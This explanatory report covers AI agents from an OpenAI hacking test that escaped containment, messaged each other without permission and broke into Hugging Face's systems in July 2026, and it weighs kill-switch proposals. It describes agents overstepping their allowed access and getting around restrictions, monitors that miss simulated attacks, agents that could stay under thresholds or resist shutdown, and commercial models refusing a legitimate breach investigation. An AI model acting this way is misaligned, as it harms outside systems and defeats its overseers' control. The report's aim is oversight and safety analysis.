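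## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the agents six days later, on 19 July. Its staff had seen warning signs since late May, but none of these led to a full stop. Most of the delay came from detecting the problem and escalating warnings to someone who understood them and could act on them.

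### From the first signs to the first shutdown

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The time the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchange messages with other agents and reach the internet, both without permission | |
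| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 32 days |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident | 8 days |
| 7 July | Tests resume after fixes | 2 days |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 4 days |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access | 2 days 10 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 days |
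| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI | 3 days |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 1 day |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 1 day |

How this time divides between detecting the harm and deciding to stop depends on which action counts as the first harmful one. The first shutdown came 8 days and 13 hours after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face, and 97% of that time had passed before the alert on 19 July. But the agents had already taken control of a service inside OpenAI's own network on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Counting from 26 June, detection took about a day and the decision to stop took another 22 days.

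Execution is harder to date. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model and closely related models, but they later found one more version, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. On the strictest count, execution took ten days, although OpenAI does not connect the last versions with any further break-in.

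### The victim stopped the agents first

Hugging Face ended the intrusion after about 58 hours. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it uses language models to sort security signals, and that a combination of these signals exposed the break-in. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had broken in on a Saturday, so detection probably took most of the 58 hours.

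noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signals during the attack, but the alerts did not rise in severity as they should have. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also finds that detection worked but escalation was inadequate. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekends may have been a factor at OpenAI too, because its alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday.

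After the stop, Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and, according to SANS, rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, because it could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software. Neither step could take back what the agents had copied, which included four private code repositories.

Customers seem to have suffered little harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and that no tampered software had reached users. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the logs and systems Hugging Face examined.

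Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not switch them off. It did not know who was running them, so it had nobody to call, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could telephone Knight in 2012. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

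On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not connect the break-in to OpenAI's agents until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July and mentioned it then, OpenAI might have stopped the agents two days sooner.

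### Where the accounts differ

Press reports differ from OpenAI's account of how it learned of its agent's role. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a Reuters report based largely on unnamed sources. Two of them said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. Staff then spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish what prompted them to look.

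OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity, and its August report attributes the discovery to an automated alert. A spokeswoman said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to its own timeline, OpenAI made the link four days after Hugging Face's notice, and information from Hugging Face confirmed the link. It is still unclear whether the alert alone started the search or the notice had already made staff watchful. Either way, OpenAI did not know about the break-in while it was happening. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the gap at a week.

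### Why the early warnings led to no full stop

OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Before July, OpenAI ran these monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on these tests. The tests also lacked many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, because their purpose was to measure the models' full hacking ability.

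Some staff noticed the agents' activity, but the information did not spread beyond them. One team saw the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to agents in the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that it could continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

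OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June. One plausible reason is that the test asked agents to attack software, so activity that would be alarming elsewhere looked normal. In terms of Lorden's formula, each suspicious action carried little information about whether something had gone wrong. The team's May observation would have carried much more, because the test did not call for agents to contact each other or reach the internet without permission.

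The number of agents also made supervision difficult. Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff struggled to monitor them all in real time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged unauthorised messages between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

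OpenAI came closest to a full stop after the incident of 5 July, when the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had used and rebuilt the service. It believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

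The repair had changed the service but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI later found that it had trained the main model while the earlier gaps were open, and that the training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. A stop only delays the harm if operators restart the system before they understand why it misbehaved. Knight's staff made a different mistake: they searched for the cause while the router was still trading. A firm can avoid both mistakes by stopping first and restarting only after finding the cause.

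OpenAI could act quickly when the people who saw a problem could also stop it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of another long-running OpenAI model revealed unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from what it had learned.

### A warning a day earlier, in hindsight

By OpenAI's own estimate, the monitoring it runs now would have alerted security staff over 24 hours ahead of the break-in at Hugging Face. If the staff had then paused the test within an hour, they would have prevented the break-in with at least 23 hours to spare.

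This is a judgment in hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and, for its review of old records, deliberately improved its monitors' ability to recognise that behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless tests the system would have flagged. Paging staff does not guarantee that they will stop a test, since they received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

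The method works only if a model writes down what it is doing. These agents often stated their plans explicitly, but research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

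Responding quickly to alerts would not help with an attack that never triggers one. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected all ten times, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

Under OpenAI's new rule, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they now have to pause it if they are still unsure. OpenAI set this rule for itself, separately from the laws that legislators have since proposed.

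The test continued on 27 June because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule staff would need a strong reason to let it continue. The new rule makes sense when a missed break-in costs far more than a needless pause. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time, and a break-in it would have prevented costs $5 million. Pausing is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the alert is real. Staff can rarely be 99% sure within half an hour that an unfamiliar alert is harmless.

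The whole process can take longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a separate target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. Even if staff meet both targets, an hour can pass between the flag and the pause, and the system may take time to detect the problem before that.

A person also has to order the pause. CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will "automatically pause the work", but in its own documents OpenAI says only that it expects its responders to pause it. The work could therefore continue if nobody answers a page at night or on a weekend. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if staff do not respond quickly.

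On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37. If the new rule had applied to that alert, the deadline for a pause would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

But to meet that deadline, staff would have had to know what to pause. The alert was for unusual activity on an internal service, and staff traced it to the hacking test only later. An alert from a chain-of-thought monitor should avoid this problem because it comes from a particular agent's reasoning. For other alerts, OpenAI is building a tool that staff could use before they have found the agent responsible. It can halt every test of a given kind, or every agent of a given type, across the company.

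If most pages are false alarms, staff may start dismissing them, as Citigroup's traders did with pop-up warnings. OpenAI has not said how many severe alerts it receives or how many lead to a pause.

### What agents can do in half an hour

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, an average of about 80 every half hour, or one every 22 seconds. The rate varied widely from day to day, according to daily counts reported by noze.

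| Day | Recorded actions | Average per half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 88 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 24 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 160 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 81 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 40 |

If both of OpenAI's 30-minute periods ran their full length, the agents could take about 160 actions at their average rate, or 320 at the rate of 11 July, before being paused. The rate in the busiest half hour must have been higher still, and the counts include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

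The number of actions is a poor measure of harm, though. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that, according to Hugging Face, most of them failed. A few did most of the damage. At 22:43 on 11 July, the agents used a single stolen credential to gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, according to noze. They had first obtained internal data 18 hours earlier, so a pause one hour after that would have come 17 hours before this much more serious breach.

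Half an hour is therefore a reasonable limit for a break-in that builds up over many hours. It would be far too long for a fault like Knight's, which cost an average of about $300 million every half hour, or for an agent that can delete a database with one request.

Activity at Hugging Face also fell before anyone intervened. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that the attack had produced little of use for the agents' tests. The cut-off on 13 July therefore probably prevented less harm than it would have two days earlier.

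Thirty minutes is also little time to prove that an alert is false. At the rate the agents acted on 11 July, a responder would have had about 11 seconds to read each action, and many of the commands were encrypted. Hugging Face used language models to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused its requests because they could not distinguish them from an attacker's, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. A company with a 30-minute deadline needs such a tool ready before an alert comes.

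### Towards automatic shutdown

Over the following weeks, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then gradually restored this work. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

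OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a stronger model it was preparing for release, might have critical hacking abilities, and it then extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That gives a company a reason to leave some work unmonitored, as OpenAI had done with these tests.

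Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". When Axios described the system in September 2026, people still decided whether to pause. An automatic stop tied to the alert of 27 June would have ended that test run two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the alert was for network scanning, which agents in a hacking test may do for legitimate reasons, so the same rule might also have stopped many harmless runs. To automate the decision without frequent false stops, OpenAI needs alerts that distinguish a permitted attack on a test target from an attack on anything else.

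## Proposals for circuit breakers and shutdown powers over AI agents

OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown would cover only its own agents. Researchers and legislators have proposed letting a market operator, a minister or another outside party stop agents that belong to someone else. Several of these proposals borrow from stock markets, a comparison that predates today's agents.

### What Bostrom and Scharre took from trading failures

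The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Flash Crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI systems that far exceed human abilities. He thought CME's preprogrammed pause showed the need for safety functions that designers install in advance and that run without human supervision, and that this need would matter much more with advanced AI. He also pointed out that the sell program kept following its rule after the assumption behind it had failed.

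Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, cited Knight's losses and the Flash Crash in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) to warn about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He proposed judging such a weapon partly by the damage it could do before a person regained control, which is close to the harm that accrues during the stop latency. In the worst case, the weapon would keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same flaw might too.

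Exchanges could add circuit breakers after 2010 because they had authority over everyone who traded on their markets, but nobody has that authority over two opposing armies. If each side's weapons reacted to the other's within seconds, a mistake could escalate before either government understood it, and neither could count on the other to respect a pause. Ammunition does at least limit the harm, since a drone with two missiles can fire only twice, whereas Knight's router could keep buying as long as it stayed connected.

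AI agents on the internet fall somewhere between these cases. They act on the systems of many owners who answer to no common authority, but most of those owners would want to help stop a runaway agent.

### Who would give the order

Current proposals differ most in who decides to stop an AI agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) would leave the decision to software. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) proposes giving it to a minister in Britain. The European Union's AI Act already requires a means of stopping certain systems, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that such laws leave most of the difficult questions unanswered. The two legislative proposals and the EU law set no time limit for a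 stop, so the latencies below are estimates.

| Proposal or law | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Likely latency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Agents' activity crosses a risk threshold | Software | A few agents, or all non-essential activity | Seconds | Research proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident has occurred | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A model, or some users' access to it | Hours to weeks | Introduced in July 2026 |
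| Sobel | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has caused a catastrophic risk | British Secretary of State | AI systems or whole data centres | Hours to days | Government rejected the idea in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The overseer's judgment | The person overseeing the system | One high-risk system | Depends on whether anyone is watching | Law since 2024, though the European Commission sought a delay |
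| Perez | Evidence that regulators and independent evaluators can inspect | Depends on where the agent can be halted | The agent at each such site, including its infrastructure | Depends on the site | Academic proposal |

### Circuit breakers for an economy of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider networks of many AI agents that hire one another and together do things none could do alone. They propose keeping these agents in a controlled market, connected to the internet and the real financial system only through monitored channels.

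Circuit breakers in this market would respond in steps to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking over computing resources. If two agents got stuck negotiating with each other and their messages rose from 10 a second to 10,000, the software might first charge more for each message or cap both agents at 10 a second. If the problem spread, it could pause all non-essential activity.

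If the first step is mild, the monitor can be more sensitive. Slowing two agents for a minute does little harm if nothing was wrong, so the operator can set a low threshold for doing so and accept frequent false alarms. Pausing the whole market needs stronger evidence. South Korea's exchange similarly suspends program trading as a step before halting all trading.

A stock market trading halt usually ends after a fixed number of minutes, whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Tomašev and colleagues would instead allow full operation again only after the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. That rule might have prevented OpenAI's mistake of 7 July, when it restarted tests before it understood its agents' behaviour. It could also extend a false stop from a few seconds to several days if nobody can explain what triggered it.

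Stopping an agent in such a network also means stopping the tasks it has delegated. If one agent has delegated to ten others, and each of those has delegated to ten more, stopping only the first leaves 110 at work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated task, and they suggest that automated overseers may need permission to interrupt agents faster than any person could.

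These safeguards all depend on how well the market is sealed off from the outside world. Agents are useful because they can affect that world, but each channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. The researchers propose that people check important outputs, but warn that agents could produce more of them than people can review. Their section on circuit breakers gives no numerical thresholds. China's experience in 2016 suggests that thresholds will be difficult to choose, since the rule can change the behaviour it measures.

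### The American bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so they had begun work on the bill before the disclosure.

The draft covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, at companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.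 A company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Knight's loss would meet the damage threshold, but Citigroup's would not. Another type is a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This type has no minimum level of harm, so a Secretary eager to act could apply it to many ordinary mistakes.

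Both types exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

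A stop under this bill would rarely be fast. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. The Secretary might have heard sooner from the news or the victim, but would still have had to establish what happened and consult two other officials. OpenAI's rule of pausing within 30 minutes unless staff can rule out danger would lead to a much earlier stop.

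For fast agents, the duty to build the switch probably matters more than the power to order its use, because a company can use its own switch at once. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved. A company that had prepared for a complete shutdown could act faster, although the draft does not require companies to rehearse one. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the scheme would still depend on private firms' cooperation.

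Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office posted in August. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted any federal power to stop AI systems by early October.

### A stop by government order, June 2026

The US government had already stopped an AI model that summer without a kill switch law. According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

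The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Full access did not return until 1 July, 19 days after the order. So a company that runs a model on its own servers can carry out an order in little more than an hour, but most of the disruption may come afterwards. Such an order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

This may also have been a false stop. The government cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders judge who was right. The stop was wider than the order required, and people using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it.

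### The British proposal

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the powers in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. To use them, the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister could act before a catastrophe happened, whereas the American draft requires that an incident has already occurred.

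The amendment also covers practical matters that the American draft omits. Data centres would need secure channels for receiving an order and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. These would shorten the time needed to carry out an order, but would not help a minister decide whether to give one. Before restarting, data centres would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. The High Court could cancel an order or award compensation.

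Shutting down a data centre would also take offline any other services hosted there, such as a hospital's booking system or a bank's records. The amendment would allow an order against a single AI system, but someone would first have to identify that system.

Members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September 2026, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere (BBC, relayed in Slashdot: *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

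The objection fits the Hugging Face case because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, which a British order could have reached only if they were in Britain. It is weaker for an agent running in a British data centre, where a local order would work. Ministers have not ruled out every such power, and *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

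Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown for their own agents so they can rapidly "pull the plug", CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. The advice is not binding, but it gives control of the shutdown to the people most likely to notice a problem early.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include many that help decide whom to hire or who gets credit, and some that control critical infrastructure. A general coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would not normally count as high-risk.

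The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to 16 months. Another article requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it presents a risk, but neither article sets a time limit for the stop to take effect.

People may not press a stop button even when one is available. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, and the danger was plainly visible. An office worker who oversees an AI system may have much less evidence of danger.

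A safe state is also harder to define for an agent than for an escalator. Suppose an agent moves $5,000 between two accounts by withdrawing it from one and then depositing it in the other. If the agent is stopped between the two steps, the money is missing from both accounts. Banks avoid this with databases that treat the two steps as one, so that either both happen or neither does. An agent that works across several companies' systems usually has no such protection. Perez notes that the law rarely specifies what a safe state is.

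### Where the means of stopping are missing

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. He kept 1,213 of them, and in roughly 80% of those nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to order a stop, or an institution to do so, for economic, social and informational harm. For physical harm and for agents, it was mostly the technical ability.

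The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops are lacking, because a system that someone stops before it does harm is unlikely to appear in a list of incidents. The difference between types of harm is more useful. If that difference is real, new powers for ministers address the less common problem with agents, and the parts of the American and British proposals that require companies to build and rehearse a shutdown would do more good.

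Perez also examined 40 laws and other documents on AI governance in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained who should coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep and when the system may restart. He proposes a duty to keep a working means of stopping an agent at each point where it can be halted, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. Because any stop can fail, he also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

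### How far the market comparison holds

An exchange's computers can measure trouble directly and refuse the next order because they receive every order on its market. But no organisation receives every action of an AI agent, since one task may involve the company that runs the model, the software that turns the model's output into commands, and several other firms' systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had records of one side of the July break-in, but they did not connect those records until a week after the break-in ended. Even exchanges have this problem when they depend on each other, as the futures and stock markets did in 2010.

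Markets also have agreed measures of trouble, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The most obvious equivalent for agents, a threshold based on how fast they act, would probably have missed the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, because they averaged only one recorded action every 22 seconds, which is slow for software.

Their messages were a much clearer sign. According to the investigation that Perez cites, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had made themselves. They should not have exchanged any, so stopping them at the first message would have been both early and justified. The most informative thresholds for agents may therefore be specific to one test or one company, which makes them hard for a legislature to write into law.

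An exchange can sometimes cancel a trade because it has a record of both sides and its members have accepted the rules in advance. But if an agent copies a company's private code, the company can't cancel the copying in the same way.

Unlike Knight's router, a capable agent could foresee a stop and resist it, for instance by learning where a threshold lies and staying just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the details of monitoring secret from the agents. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds, partly so that traders know what to expect. Secrecy would make the rules harder to evade, but it would also prevent honest owners from planning for them and outsiders from checking whether they work.

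A more serious possibility is that an agent resists being stopped. Suppose it scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if someone stops it first, and it expects a 30% chance of being stopped. Disabling the stop raises its expected score from 7 to 10. If its designers also give it 10 for being stopped, it gains nothing by resisting. But if they set that score even slightly higher, it has a reason to get itself stopped. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proves more generally that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

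This result is about idealised agents, and it is not clear that today's language models pursue one goal so consistently. Still, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded a model for getting around restrictions, so resistance to shutdown could develop without anyone intending it.

The comparison with markets works best inside a system that one company controls. Railway, for example, receives every request to delete a volume on its servers and can refuse, delay or reverse it, much as an exchange can with an order. The comparison becomes less useful as the agent can reach more companies' systems.

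### Fast stops and careful agents

Automatic stops can address the complaint that people are too slow, because software can check every action as it happens without relying on the agent. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and that also blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for systems that check those credentials, but an agent that has found another password, as the one at PocketOS did, could use that instead.

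A stop could also be built into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. The delay before such a stop took effect would depend on how long each licence lasted. With one-day licences, an agent could run for up to 24 hours after the authorities decided to stop it. One-minute licences would make the delay much shorter, but a brief failure of the licensing service would shut down every chip that relied on it.

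The objection to relying on any of these is that some harm is complete before a stop can begin. A supporter can reply that the automatic check should then come before the action, like the hard blocks that caught most of Citigroup's mistaken basket. That is right wherever someone has thought to install such a check, so the disagreement is about actions nobody expected. PocketOS did not know its token could delete a database, so the last safeguard was the agent's own judgment about whether to use it.

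Bostrom praised the automatic pause of 2010, but for the most advanced AI systems he regarded external controls as a temporary aid at best. He thought their safety would eventually have to come from their own goals. He may well be right about those systems. There is less reason to rely on the goals of today's agents, since agents at PocketOS, Replit and OpenClaw all broke explicit written instructions.

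Restrained models can also stop when they shouldn't, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in. Training an agent to hesitate more often will prevent some disasters but also delay a lot of legitimate work, some of it urgent.

Automatic stops also do not entirely remove the need for trust. If a monitor like OpenAI's, which reads a model's written reasoning, triggers the stop, the stop still depends on the agent's honesty.

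Both safeguards sometimes fail, so it makes sense to use them together. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 would end in a destructive mistake, or 100 a day. Training that halves the mistakes would leave 50, and limits that block 90% of them would leave 10. Using both would leave five if the safeguards failed independently, which is the condition Tomašev and colleagues set for layered defences. In practice the number would probably be higher, because a careful agent avoids the obvious mistakes, which are also the ones people write limits for.

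### Buying time, and what it costs

A company can also slow its agents down until people can keep up. The simplest way is a rate limit. If each of n agents may take b actions at once and r actions a second after that, the number they can take before a stop at time T is at most

N = n × (b + rT)

If a person needs five minutes to stop an agent that deletes 200 files a second, the agent deletes 60,000 files before it stops. A limit with b = 20 and r = 2 reduces that to 620, but it also makes a legitimate job of 60,000 deletions take more than eight hours instead of five minutes.

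By the same formula, ten agents that each have this limit can together delete 6,200 files, so a single limit for the whole account is safer. The limit also has to count files rather than commands, because one command can delete thousands of files.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest small charges on agents' dealings with each other, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. At one cent a message, an honest task that needs 1,000 messages costs $10, while a runaway agent that sends 4 million costs its owner $40,000. The charge gives owners a reason to watch their agents, but a faulty program may keep running whatever the cost, as Knight's router did. A prepaid balance works better because the agent has to stop when the money runs out, which would be after 5,000 messages with $50 in the account.

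Waiting periods help with a single destructive action, which a rate limit cannot. They restore the time between fault and hazard that engineers have in a process plant. If an action takes effect only after a delay d, a stop prevents all of the harm as long as T is shorter than d. But the delays add up, and a job with 20 sequential steps, each delayed by an hour, takes at least 20 hours. Companies will therefore want to delay only the actions they cannot easily reverse, such as sending an e-mail, and not those they can, such as moving one to the trash. Someone has to decide in advance which actions to delay.

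A delay can also do harm. When a customer asks a firm to erase private data, or an administrator wants to remove a leaked password from a public page, every extra hour is a risk. An exception for urgent requests would help, but an agent could learn to label its requests as urgent, so the firm would have to let only people use the exception.

Undo functions avoid the wait by letting the action go ahead and keeping what is needed to reverse it. They get harder to use as other people build on the result. If an agent wrongly changes 500 prices in an online shop at 9 a.m. and customers place 80 orders by 10, restoring the 9 a.m. database also erases the orders. The shop needs a record of exactly what the agent changed so that it can reverse only those changes. Tomašev and colleagues propose a log of agents' actions that nobody can alter, which would make this possible. The shop would still have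 to decide what to do about the 80 orders placed at the wrong price.

One proposal for harm that nobody can reverse is compensation. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-consequence task, and the injured party could receive it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The size of the bond is hard to set. A $10,000 deposit would cover a few days of lost bookings at a small firm but not the theft of a large company's private code, and few small developers could afford a bond large enough to cover such a theft.
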